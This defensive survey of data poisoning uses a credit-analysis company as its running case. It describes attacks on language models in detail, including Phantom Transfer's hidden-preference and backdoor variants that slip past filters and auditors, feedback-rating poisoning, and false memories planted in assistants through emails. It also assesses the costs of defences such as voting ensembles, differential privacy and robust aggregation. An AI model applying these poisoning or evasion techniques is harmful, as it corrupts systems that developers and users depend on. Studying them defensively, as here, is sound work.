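A perfect filter scores 1. The best of the ten configurations scored 0.378, with a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388, so it missed most of the poison and most of the examples it flagged were clean. Five caught nothing, and the other four scored below 0.14. Furukawa and Oprea also helped the detectors by setting them to flag 2% of the examples, which was the true share of poison in the mixture and a figure the company would not know.

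Results on captioned images are much better. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reason in *TraceGuard* that a small set of poisoned examples has to push the model in a common direction to have any effect. The examples therefore tend to share a pattern even when each looks normal. Their filter measures, among other things, how often a phrase recurs across the captions and whether similar pictures have similar captions. It ranks all the examples on several such measures, looks for those near the top of more than one ranking, and works out from the data how many to remove.

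Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and kept 94.6% of the clean data. The next-best method at removing poison removed 46.9% of it and kept 77.0% of the clean data. Attacks on models trained on the filtered data succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 set-ups, although in one of those 13 the attack had barely worked before filtering.

The share of clean data that the filter discarded varied widely around this average, from none to 16% depending on the attack. The filter also removed 5% to 10% of the data in collections that contained no poison, and 20% in one that combined several sources. The never-poisoned twin showed the same kind of loss from backdoor removal. Losses on unpoisoned data are the relevant figures for a company that has probably not been attacked.

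High recall did not always stop the attack either. TraceGuard removed 91% of one attack's poison, but the remaining 9% was enough to keep the success rate at about 94%. It missed another attack's poison at every rate tested below 5% of the data, and most attackers would stay far below that level. Attackers who knew how the filter worked could also evade it in some cases. For one backdoor, using two alternative phrasings cut TraceGuard's recall from 100% to 13%.

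### Poison that looks like ordinary answers

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) describes an attack that defeats filters even when the defender knows exactly how the attack works. It builds on an earlier finding called subliminal learning, in which a model fine-tuned on another model's output can pick up that model's preferences, even from text unrelated to them.

The attacker gives a "teacher" model hidden instructions to love a target, which in the main tests was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The teacher then writes short answers to the questions in Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 general-purpose instructions. Next, the attacker deletes every answer that hints at the target, using about 100 search patterns and three passes by a language model judge. The remaining answers look like a dataset for teaching brevity. For example, when asked to convert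 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, the teacher wrote "59°".

The researchers fine-tuned four "student" models on these answers and asked each one 50 variations of a question about its favourites, such as its favourite leader or country. On average, the students named the target 51% of the time, compared with 0.25% for students trained on answers from a teacher without the hidden instructions. The preference passed between models from different developers, which had not happened in earlier experiments on subliminal learning.

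Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that work on the data alone. They tested six of them on all four students and all four targets. One of the six, which removed a tenth of the data at random, served as a baseline.

| Treatment of the poisoned data | Attack success rate after training |
|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random | 55.7% |
| Remove items with unusually frequent words | 51.6% |
| The same, using a clean version of the dataset for comparison | 52.8% |
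| Judge that looks for suspicious themes | 53.3% |
| Judge with a full description of the attack | 47.7% |
| Paraphrase every answer with another model | 35.9% |

The fully informed judge was given the target, the method and the kind of wording to look for, but it removed only 1.4% to 5.8% of the items, even though every item came from the biased teacher. Paraphrasing worked best but still left the success rate more than a hundred times higher than after clean training. By contrast, the word filter and the judge both caught every example of a conventional backdoor that relied on an odd trigger word.

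The researchers tested the other five defences on one student, GPT-4.1 Mini. Four of them convert each item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then look for odd groups or outliers. These four left attack success rates between 30% and 82%. The fifth was a classifier trained on real samples of the poison, which no ordinary defender would have. It eliminated the attack for Stalin but left success rates of 34% to 56% for the other three targets.

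Examining the trained model worked better in some cases. The researchers asked student models directly about their preferences and had a second model judge the replies. The second model flagged every test of the standard attack, but also 30% of tests on clean models. Having a student complete a phrase such as "My loyalty is to" gave mixed results. Petri, a tool that uses one model to question another, barely distinguished poisoned students from clean ones.

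The researchers also built a version with a backdoor, in which the preference for Catholicism appears mainly when a question mentions Reagan. The backdoor survived the informed judge and paraphrasing, and direct questions and unfinished phrases were much less effective at exposing it. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to ask a question that includes it.

### Why the percentage matters for one attack and not the other

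The success of Phantom Transfer depended on the percentage of the data that was poisoned. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, both of which are 40%. Souly and colleagues had instead found that the number of poisoned examples mattered and the percentage hardly did.

The trigger is a more likely explanation for the difference than the stage of training, because Souly and colleagues got the same result in fine-tuning. Ordinary text never contains the word SUDO in angle brackets, so training on more clean text doesn't change how the model responds to it. The standard form of Phantom Transfer has no trigger and slightly shifts the tone of answers to ordinary questions. Training on clean answers to similar questions counteracts that shift, so the result depends on the ratio of poisoned to clean answers. Neither study tested this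 explanation, but one way to test it would be to vary the poisoned share in the version of Phantom Transfer that has a backdoor.

The company needs different precautions against the two attacks. A borrower who submits a few dozen false accounts could plant a backdoor with a trigger but could not reach 40% of the training data. A contractor who supplies all the example answers for a round of fine-tuning could reach that share, and so could anyone who tampers with the model that generates the answers. Limiting each supplier's share should therefore help against Phantom Transfer even though filters don't, but the company can enforce the limit only if it records provenance. The limit would help much less against a trigger that needs 50 examples, so for that attack the company has to rely more on training methods such as differential privacy or voting among several models.

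### Which genuine records go first

Filters that miss poison still remove genuine data. A filter with a 5% false positive rate discards 2,600 of 52,000 clean examples. If the dataset also contains 250 poisoned examples and the filter catches 99% of them, or about 248, only 9% of the 2,848 examples it flags are poisoned. The company could have people check the flagged examples instead of deleting them, but at two minutes each that would take about 95 hours. Reviewers might also miss the poison, since Phantom Transfer's examples looked harmless even to the researchers who devised it.

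Losing 2,600 examples at random would probably do little harm to a model trained on the other 49,400. Filters don't choose at random, though, because most of them look for whatever is unusual. The word filter in *Phantom Transfer* shows how this works. For each word it computes

ratio = frequency in the new data / frequency in the reference data

and it removes any item that contains even one word whose ratio exceeds a threshold. To avoid dividing by zero, it gives words that are missing from the reference data a small positive frequency. Suppose the new accounts and the reference accounts contain the same number of words, and a dialect term for a type of fishing lease appears 40 times in the new accounts and never in the reference set. If the filter counts the missing word as one appearance, the ratio is 40. A common word such as "profit" will have a ratio close to 1. The filter could remove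 every fishing business that uses the term, however honest its accounts.

In the experiment, the filter picked out computer code. It removed, for example, a short program for sorting numbers and a database query, apparently because of their formatting. These items count as correct detections because they came from the poisoned dataset, but their only suspicious feature was that code was rare in the data used for comparison.

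Li and colleagues also note that harmless but rare examples can get extreme scores on TraceGuard's measures, and they warn that uneven removal can change the mix of sources in a dataset. The 20% loss from their mixed collection, against 5% to 10% from single sources, suggests that variety can make harmless data look like poison. Carlini and colleagues cite an earlier warning by Birhane and colleagues that careless filtering is likely to erase the experiences of marginalised people. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured a fall in worst-group accuracy, which shows how such a loss can harm the finished model. None of these studies counted how many records in a particular dialect a poison filter removes, so the argument about dialects rests only on how the filters work.

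Carlini and colleagues found that 22 of the 35 non-English Wikipedias they examined were easier to poison than the English one, mainly because their snapshots were more predictable. A developer who dropped the riskier sources would lose much of the little text that exists in some of those languages.

### A trusted reference set

The company can measure these losses if it holds back a set of records that it has checked against independent evidence, such as audited accounts and the final outcome of each loan. It runs the filter on this set and counts the flags, all of which are false positives because the records are genuine. If the filter flags 5% of the reference set and 5% of a new delivery, the result is no reason to suspect the delivery. This comparison would have shown that the word filter failed against Phantom Transfer, where it flagged between 4% and 5% of the poisoned data and 3.6%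 of clean data.

The company should count the flags separately for each sector, region and language, which requires more records than an overall figure. If the true false positive rate is *p* and the reference set contains *n* records of one kind, the standard error of the estimate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a filter removes 5% of records, the standard error of the measured removal rate is 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 records but 3.1 points for 50. With 50 fishing businesses, the company could tell that a filter was removing half of them, but it could not reliably distinguish a removal rate of 5% from one of 8%.

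The company also needs the reference set to test the finished model, so it has to keep these records out of training. Holding back 50 retailers out of thousands makes little difference, but if the archive contains only 80 fishing businesses, holding back 50 would remove most of what the model could learn about fishing. For such small groups, the company may do better to hold back only a few records, train on the rest, and have a person check every item that the filter flags.

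## Training so that poisoned data does less harm

Some poisoned data will probably get past the checks, so the credit-analysis company also needs to train its model so that a few false records can't determine an answer. It can train many models on separate parts of the data and use their most common answer, limit how much any one record can change the model's weights, or penalise large changes in the model's output when its input changes slightly. All three methods can reduce accuracy.

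### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a voting scheme with a guarantee that holds against any poisoning attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. It has three steps:

1. A hash of each record decides which of *k* parts the record belongs to. The hash depends only on the record itself, so adding a false record can't move genuine ones to another part.
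2. The company trains one model on each part. It sorts the records and fixes the random seed, so that the same data always produces the same model.
3. Every model answers each question, and the most common answer wins.

A false record ends up in only one part, so it can affect only one model. Assume the worst, that one false record is enough to make that model give any answer the attacker likes. Suppose 180 models predict that a borrower will default and 40 predict that it won't. Each poisoned record can take one vote from the majority and give it to the minority, which narrows the gap of 140 by two. After 70 such records the vote is tied at 110 each. The attacker therefore can't change the answer with 70 records if ties go to the original answer, or with 69 if they go to the rival. In general, if the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the number of poisoned records that cannot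 change the answer is

(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2, rounded down

where *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

This number is for records that the attacker adds or deletes. Altering a record counts as a deletion plus an addition, because the new version may hash to a different part. The same vote therefore protects against only about 35 altered records. The guarantee also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes, provided that the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data. That condition may not hold if the company fine-tunes all its models from one foundation model that already contains a backdoor, and they may then all vote for the attacker's answer.

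Voting also works only for questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a borrower will default. If 220 language models each wrote an explanation of the accounts, hardly any two would match, so there would be no majority answer.

### Less data for each model

Even a unanimous vote among *k* models can withstand at most *k*/2 poisoned records, so a guarantee against 250 documents needs at least 500 models, each trained on about one five-hundredth of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect of splitting the data this way on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The last column shows how many added or deleted training images the vote could withstand while still classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

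| Models | Images per model | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned images withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

These results don't include an undefended model for comparison, but the never-poisoned models that Xu and colleagues trained on the same photographs, with a different network, scored about 94%. Using 50 models therefore probably lowers accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, while protecting against nine bad images in 50,000. Using 250 models reduced accuracy and also weakened the guarantee, because the votes of poorly trained models are more divided, which shrinks the winning margin. Voting worked much better on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which are easier to learn from a few examples. With 1,200 models, it reached 95.85% accuracy and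 withstood 448 poisoned images.

Splitting the data reduces accuracy most on rare kinds of record. If the company divided the records of 80 fishing businesses among 50 models, each model would train on only one or two businesses. Inference also takes much more computation, since every model has to process every question.

### Better guarantees from the same data

The scheme can recover much of the lost accuracy if the attacker can change only labels. In a second version, every model learns general visual features from all the images without their labels, then learns the categories from the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.52% to 89.02%, and the vote withstood 392 changed labels. The company could use this version against a contractor who mislabels loans, but not against a borrower who submits false accounts.

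*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar recovery in accuracy for models that classify items partly by the links between them. Splitting the labels among 100 models cut accuracy to just over 20%, and letting the models supply some of the missing labels restored it to 70–80%. But when the attacker could tamper with both labels and links, almost no guarantee remained against even a single change.

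Other work improves the guarantee. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each record in several models according to a fixed pattern. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that one changed label always flips a model's vote. Its method calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand, then finds the smallest number that would alter the overall result. With one choice of settings on CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 10 models withstood a median of 219 changed labels, while an ensemble of 1,000 withstood 173. A single model trained on all the data often had a stronger guarantee than the corresponding ensemble.

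The company couldn't apply this calculation to its language model, because the calculation covers only changed labels and is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, which are a mathematical idealisation. But the result suggests that splitting the data so finely was partly a way to make the proof easy.

### Limiting the influence of one record

Differential privacy keeps a single model but restricts what it can learn from any one record. Let *M*(*D*) be the model that a randomised training method *M* produces from a dataset *D*. The method is differentially private if, for every two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record and every set *S* of possible models,

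P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets how much one record can change the probabilities, and δ (delta) is a tiny extra allowance. A smaller ε means a stricter guarantee. The definition is about privacy, but if *S* is the set of models that contain a certain backdoor, the formula also limits how much one false record can raise the probability of that backdoor.

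The usual way to meet the definition is DP-SGD, or differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples, calculates for each one the change to the weights that would reduce the model's error (the gradient), and applies the average. DP-SGD alters this procedure:

1. It computes each example's gradient separately and scales down any that is longer than a limit *C*. This is called clipping.
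2. It adds the clipped gradients together.
3. It adds random noise to the total, in proportion to *C*.
4. It divides by the batch size and updates the weights.

Clipping caps the contribution of each example, and the noise hides most of what remains. Like the filters on training data, clipping and noise also affect unusual but honest businesses, whose records may produce large gradients. To find out which of the two reduces its model's accuracy, a company can copy the design of *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), which trains each model without protection, with clipping alone, and with clipping and noise.

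### Why the guarantee fails against 250 records

Suppose training on clean data would produce a backdoored model with probability *p*₀, and leave δ aside. An attacker who adds *k* false records can do so one at a time, and the definition applies at every step:

*p*₁ ≤ *e*^ε × *p*₀

*p*₂ ≤ *e*^ε × *p*₁ ≤ *e*^(2ε) × *p*₀

and so on, until

*p*ₖ ≤ *e*^(*k*ε) × *p*₀

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) use the same steps in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* to limit how close an attacker can bring a model to a chosen target. They also show that a δ above zero weakens the protection further.

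The limit rises quickly with the number of false records. If *p*₀ is 0.1% and ε is 2, one false record can raise the probability to at most 0.7%, two to 5.5% and three to 40%. With four, the limit is 298%, so it no longer restricts the probability. With 250 records, as in the study by Souly and colleagues, the multiplier is *e*^500, or about 10^217. To keep the multiplier to 10 for 250 records, ε would have to be about 0.009.

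An attack can fail even when the theoretical guarantee is too weak to rule it out. Ma and colleagues attacked simple private models, assuming that the attacker knew all the training data and the method but not the random noise. The attacks worked once the attacker could poison enough records, but they did less damage than the theory allows. Differential privacy may therefore protect better in practice than in theory, or stronger attacks may exist. Repeated triggers are a particular reason for caution. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of a privately trained language model, that such a model can generally learn a fact that many training sequences contain. A trigger planted in 250 documents also appears in many sequences, so the model may learn it too.

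### The loss in VaultGemma

VaultGemma has a billion weights and was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy when Google released it in September 2025. Its guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The privacy unit, meaning the "one record" in the definition, is a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person, a company or a document. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), a long document can fill several sequences, and the sampling could include the same document up to seven times. Each repeat counts as a separate unit, so one poisoned document that appeared seven times could have a multiplier of *e*^14, about 1.2 million.

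The report compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with the larger GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24% | 39.75% | 6.00% |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likely next sentence) | 39.09% | 61.04% | 47.91% |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78% | 71.34% | 51.10% |
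| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16% | 49.28% | not given |

The gap ranges from 3 points on social situations to nearly 29 on general knowledge. Not all of it comes from privacy, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) compares VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data but is about twice the size. The researchers asked the models to write encyclopaedia articles, split the text into individual claims and checked each one against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2. The older GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although Wikipedia's articles on those topics appeared only after its release.

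Private training also needs more computing power. Sinha and McKenna advise training a much smaller model with much larger batches than usual, because a larger batch dilutes the noise. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences. Its training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips and covered about 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion. Google says the resulting model is about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

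VaultGemma seems to have had no larger successor in 2026. Google's *JAX-Privacy* (2026) describes private fine-tuning of models with several billion weights, but still uses VaultGemma as its example of private training from scratch.

The credit-analysis company would be fine-tuning, so another experiment by Ramesh and colleagues is closer to its case. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. The privacy unit was 512 tokens, and the test articles were newer than the model's original training data. These are the shares of correct claims:

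| Training | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning added about four to five points, and private fine-tuning lost most or all of that gain. Despite this loss, an ε of 8 is far too weak to guarantee any protection against poisoning. In the earlier example with a 0.1% starting probability, a single false record would raise the upper limit on that probability above 100%.

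A company could easily miss this loss. Researchers often judge private models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Ramesh and colleagues found that private models often had better perplexity than the ordinary model but made more false claims.

### Penalising sensitivity to the input

Input-gradient regularisation works against backdoors because a trigger is a small change to the input with a large effect on the output. At each training step, the computer calculates the ordinary error *L*, then how quickly *L* would change if the input *x* changed slightly. It squares that rate, multiplies it by a chosen strength κ (kappa) and adds the result to the error:

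total = *L* + κ × ‖∇ₓ*L*‖²

The training then reduces the total. A large κ produces a smoother model.

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* analyses this penalty in kernel regression, a method that predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples, and that serves as an exact model of very wide neural networks. The attacker plants a cluster of nearly identical examples with a false label. These shift the model's output by some amount Δ when the trigger is present. They also leave a spike in the curvature of the error, a direction in which it bends unusually sharply, and a defender can search for that spike. For one common similarity measure,

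spike = (*r*² / ℓ⁴) × Δ²

where *r* is the distance between the triggered input and the planted examples, and ℓ is the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. If ℓ is 1 and *r* is 0.1, the trigger keeps 99.5% of its full effect, but the spike is only a hundredth of Δ². As *r* shrinks further, the spike vanishes and the backdoor still works.

The proof therefore applies to defenders who look for this spike, and doesn't rule out other methods, such as reconstructing the trigger or tracing the records to their source. In experiments on image networks, attacks similarly became effective at lower levels of poison than those at which the spike revealed them.

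Another theorem is that the fit to the training data always worsens as κ rises. The experiments also measured the effect on new images. In the set of experiments below, the attacker put a small L-shaped mark on about 2% of the training images and gave them a false label. The defender also trained on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images.

| Strength κ | Clean accuracy, 90 passes | Attack success rate, 90 passes | Clean accuracy, 450 passes | Attack success rate, 450 passes |
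|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

With 90 passes through the data, raising κ from 10,000 to 100,000 cut the attack success rate from 82% to under 7% and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. The total loss of accuracy is probably larger, since even the weakest setting here includes some penalty.

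These results only modestly support the paper's recommendation of longer training as a way to get both accuracy and safety. At the highest κ, training for 450 passes recovered 3.9 points of accuracy but also brought the attack success rate back up to 71%. That model was no better than one trained for 90 passes at κ = 30,000. Longer training gave a small gain elsewhere, improving accuracy from 80.85% to 82.28% at an attack success rate of about 82%.

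### Whether protection must reduce accuracy

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* concludes that no defence can eliminate poisoning without limiting what a model can express. But its theorem covers only one penalty in one type of model, and it concerns the fit to the training data. A model that fits its training data less closely may do better or worse on new data. Accuracy on new images fell in the experiments, but this doesn't prove that every defence must reduce accuracy.

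More generally, a model that can learn a rare pattern from five genuine records can also learn a false one from five forged records that look just as genuine. A training method that stops the model learning from the forgeries will also stop it learning from the genuine records, unless the method can use other information, such as where the records came from. Ramesh and colleagues observed the effect on genuine records when they used DP-SGD to teach GPT-2 invented facts. At an ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. Without the noise, it learned facts that appeared once per pass.

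Better learning methods and more data can reduce the accuracy lost to protection. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction needs *n* clean examples, a dataset of *N* can tolerate a number of poisoned examples roughly proportional to *N*/*n*. Suppose a company has 100,000 records and a model needs 500 to become accurate. The company can train 200 accurate models on separate records and have them vote on each prediction. If nearly all of them agree, an attacker needs about 100 false records to overturn the vote. If a better method needs only 50 records per model, the company can train 2,000 models and withstand about 1,000 false records at the same accuracy. The conjecture also implies that voting is close to the best possible defence, provided that it uses the most data-efficient learning method.

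The 250-document result showed that more data does not automatically help, but Souly and colleagues trained each model on the whole dataset. With voting, extra data adds protection because each false record reaches only one model. Voting does not help a category with few records, so the company could get a strong guarantee for retailers and almost none for its 80 fishing businesses.

All these results concern poisoned training data. A separate dispute concerns attackers who instead alter the input at run time, such as a borrower who rewords its accounts to get a better rating. The two are easy to confuse because the defences overlap. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* notes that its penalty is closely related to adversarial training, which means training a model on deliberately altered inputs.

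The argument that some loss of accuracy at run time is unavoidable depends on which information the attacker can change. Suppose an audited cash balance predicts default correctly for 90% of borrowers, and a hundred unaudited details each do so for 62%. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 99% of the time. But a borrower who can rewrite all hundred details can reverse the majority, so a model that has to withstand this must rely on the cash balance and accept 90% accuracy, a loss of about nine points that more training data would not recover.

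That reasoning fails if borrowers can make only small changes and the accounts of healthy and failing businesses differ by more than those changes. A rule can then be both accurate and robust, and the company may find one with more data or better training. The company could also leave the training unchanged and have more of the details audited, which would make them harder to falsify.

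## Controlling how a deployed system learns from new data

Even if the credit-analysis company checks its archive and trains its model carefully, the model starts to go out of date as soon as it is on sale. Tax rules change, and failing businesses find new ways to disguise their accounts. The company therefore has to keep training the deployed system on new data, which an attacker can also poison. Most controls on this data delay or restrict what the system learns, so they mainly reduce its adaptability.

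### How new material gets in

*When to Retrain* (2026) describes retraining models on a schedule as the common default among companies. An attacker can poison the new records used for retraining, just like the original training data. Souly and colleagues needed only a few dozen examples to plant a backdoor by fine-tuning, and that many would fit easily into a month's new records.

Developers also train models on users' upvotes and downvotes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can use these ratings to poison a model, even though users don't write the answers they rate. The attacker told a model to flip a coin and reply with either a true statement or a false one, then upvoted the false one. After training on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them the attacker's, the model chose the false statement in 65% of multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, up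 from 5%. When the model had to write its own answers, false claims appeared in only 16% of them, even with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000. Insecure code was easier to plant, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions after 200 poisoned ratings.

A searchable document store works without any training. The system finds the documents most similar to a question and gives them to the model with the question, so a planted document takes effect immediately. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) cites an attack called PoisonedRAG that succeeded about 90% of the time with five planted texts per question.

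An assistant with persistent memory saves notes from conversations, emails and web pages, and looks them up in later sessions. Karunanidhi took 120 questions about users' past conversations and, for each one, had a language model write three short exchanges asserting a wrong answer. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the planted exchange gave the number as 15. These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the memory store and cut accuracy from 85% to 30%.

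An outsider can plant false memories in an AI assistant by sending it messages. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent assistants ordinary-looking emails and calendar invitations containing false information. The assistants stored about 98% of it, and on average a false memory changed what the assistant did about 60% of the time. According to IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, most such attacks so far have been demonstrations by researchers.

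Federated learning lets several organisations train one model without sharing their records. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends the changes to the weights, called an update, to a central server, which averages the updates. A dishonest participant can send any numbers it likes. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) presents a framework for banks and hospitals. In an experiment in the paper, an attack cut accuracy from 84% to 68%. The F1 score fell from 0.722 to 0.030, which means the model had almost stopped detecting the rare cases it was meant to find.

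### Waiting before using new data

A waiting period for new records stops only the poisoned records that someone notices and reports before the period ends. An odd phrase in the footnotes of a healthy company's accounts could go unnoticed however long the wait.

Waiting also makes the system's answers more out of date. *When to Retrain* points out that even without a wait, the old model keeps answering until its replacement is live. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) measured a related delay, the time before a system learns the correct answer to each case. On one group of data streams, cutting the delay to a quarter of its length raised performance by 2,447 points on the study's own scale, and removing it raised performance by 1,796. On another stream, removing the delay lowered performance by 21,179 points. Newer data therefore does not always improve performance, so the company should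 measure the effect on its own records. It can retrain last year's model without the latest two weeks of data and compare the two models' errors.

Waiting to train on new data harms a fraud detector more, because fraudsters change their methods quickly. In an illustrative example, a bank receives 1,000 fraudulent payments a week and retrains its detector weekly. For each week of delay, the detector misses another 4% of the fraud. A 14-day wait therefore lets through 80 more fraudulent payments a week, or 4,160 a year.

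Suppose that one poisoned update makes the detector miss an extra 600 payments a week, and that the bank takes three weeks to notice. The update causes 1,800 extra missed payments, about as many as the wait causes in 22 weeks. But the bank won't catch every poisoned update during the wait. If it catches half, the wait prevents an average of 900 missed payments per attempted attack, so it is justified only if the bank faces about five or more attempts a year.

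| Illustrative figures | 3-day wait | 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fraud missed per year | 891 | 4,160 |
| Share of poisoned updates caught | 30% | 50% |
| Missed fraud avoided per attempt | 540 | 900 |
| Attempts per year needed to justify the wait | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The 14-day wait beats the 3-day wait only if the bank expects more than nine attempts a year, because the extra 11 days let through 3,269 more payments a year and prevent only 360 missed payments per attempt. If the bank could notice and undo a bad update within three days, the update would cause 257 missed payments instead of 1,800, and it would take 32 attempts a year to justify the 14-day wait.

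The bank could also delay only the riskiest records. It could train on its own investigators' findings at once but wait before using customers' claims that a suspicious payment was genuine, because a fraudster has most to gain from forging those claims.

### Limiting what one contributor can add

In *LLM Hypnosis*, adding ordinary ratings did little to weaken the attack. Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones in a test with fake financial news, and the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. They conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share of the total.

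Capping the number of ratings per account forces an attacker to control more accounts. With a cap of five, an attacker who needs 100 ratings has to control 20 accounts, which is easy on a free website but difficult when every account belongs to a bank with a signed contract. The cap also slows the correction of real errors. If a bank reports 200 genuine mistakes, the company trains on only five of them. The company could instead apply each bank's corrections only to the answers that bank receives, which would limit any damage to that bank but leave other clients with the original mistakes.

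Federated learning needs a different limit, because a single update can contain very large changes. Many servers therefore replace the average with a rule that ignores or shrinks updates far from the rest. But an honest participant with unusual data also sends an unusual update. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give an example in which about half the participants send +1 and the others −1. The true average is close to 0, but the median is +1 or −1, and half the participants have no influence on it.

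They then trained a model to read handwritten digits with 20 participants and no attacker. Some digits were much rarer than others.

| Rule for combining updates | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Krum: keep the one update closest to its neighbours | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Median of each weight | 97.72% | 80.36% |
| Geometric median: the point with the least total distance to all updates | 98.62% | 82.60% |
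| Centred clipping: shorten distant updates | 98.78% | 98.78% |

When participants held different data, accuracy was 18 points lower with the median than with the average, even though every participant was honest. The model had learned only the most common digits. Averaging the updates in small random groups before taking the median reduces this loss, but one bad update then corrupts its whole group's average.

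*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) reports similar tests on data from real hospitals, where there are too few participants for much grouping. On skin images from six centres with no attacker, accuracy averaged across lesion types was 49.6% for plain averaging and 44.3% for the median. A single attacker lowered the score of plain averaging by 9.4 points and those of the robust rules by 2.2 to 5.5. Under attack, the median would therefore score between 39% and 42%, against 40% for plain averaging, so it may give no benefit even then.

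The participant that loses influence can be small or large. In a heart disease dataset it was the Swiss hospital, which had 30 patients, but among the skin centres the median gave the largest one only 48% of an equal share of influence. Giving larger participants more weight creates another danger. The largest skin centre held 53.4% of the images, so a median weighted by data copied its update. When that centre attacked, the model performed little better than chance.

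Malkani recommends centred clipping without such weights. It lost only 0.2 points on the skin images when every participant was honest, but it isn't always the strongest protection. When the largest region in a breast cancer dataset attacked, the damage was 8.7 points with clipping and 3.6 with the median.

Excluding a large participant reduces performance considerably even when it is an attacker. When the largest skin centre attacked, the median, geometric median and clipping lost 7.5 to 10.4 points because the centre's honest data was missing, and only 2.9 to 3.8 points because of its false updates.

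Adding privacy protection can undo part of a robust rule's benefit. In the framework for banks and hospitals, a robust rule raised F1 under attack from 0.030 to 0.393, but adding noise for differential privacy lowered it to 0.119. The noise disturbs the ordering of values that the rule uses to identify outliers.

### Approving what an assistant remembers

An assistant does better on long tasks when it saves and looks up more notes, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that doing so also gives attackers more opportunities. The obvious remedy is to screen each note before the assistant saves it.

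Screening the text alone doesn't work against plain falsehoods. The filter in the memory system that Karunanidhi tested caught 83% of hidden instructions in one benchmark but rejected none of the 360 false memories. A false number of playlists looks the same as a true one, so a filter would need the correct number to tell them apart.

The source of a note is more informative. *MemPoison* (2026) found that false memories arriving through tools or other AI agents corrupted answers more often than those typed in by users. Torres and colleagues built the source into approval rules at three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a language model rates each note from 0 to 1 for its usefulness *u*, its reliability *r*, how identifiable its source is, *o*, and how much its type could change the assistant's behaviour, *t*. The assistant saves the note only if

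0.6*u* + 0.4*r* > 0.4 and *t* × (1 − *o*) < 0.6

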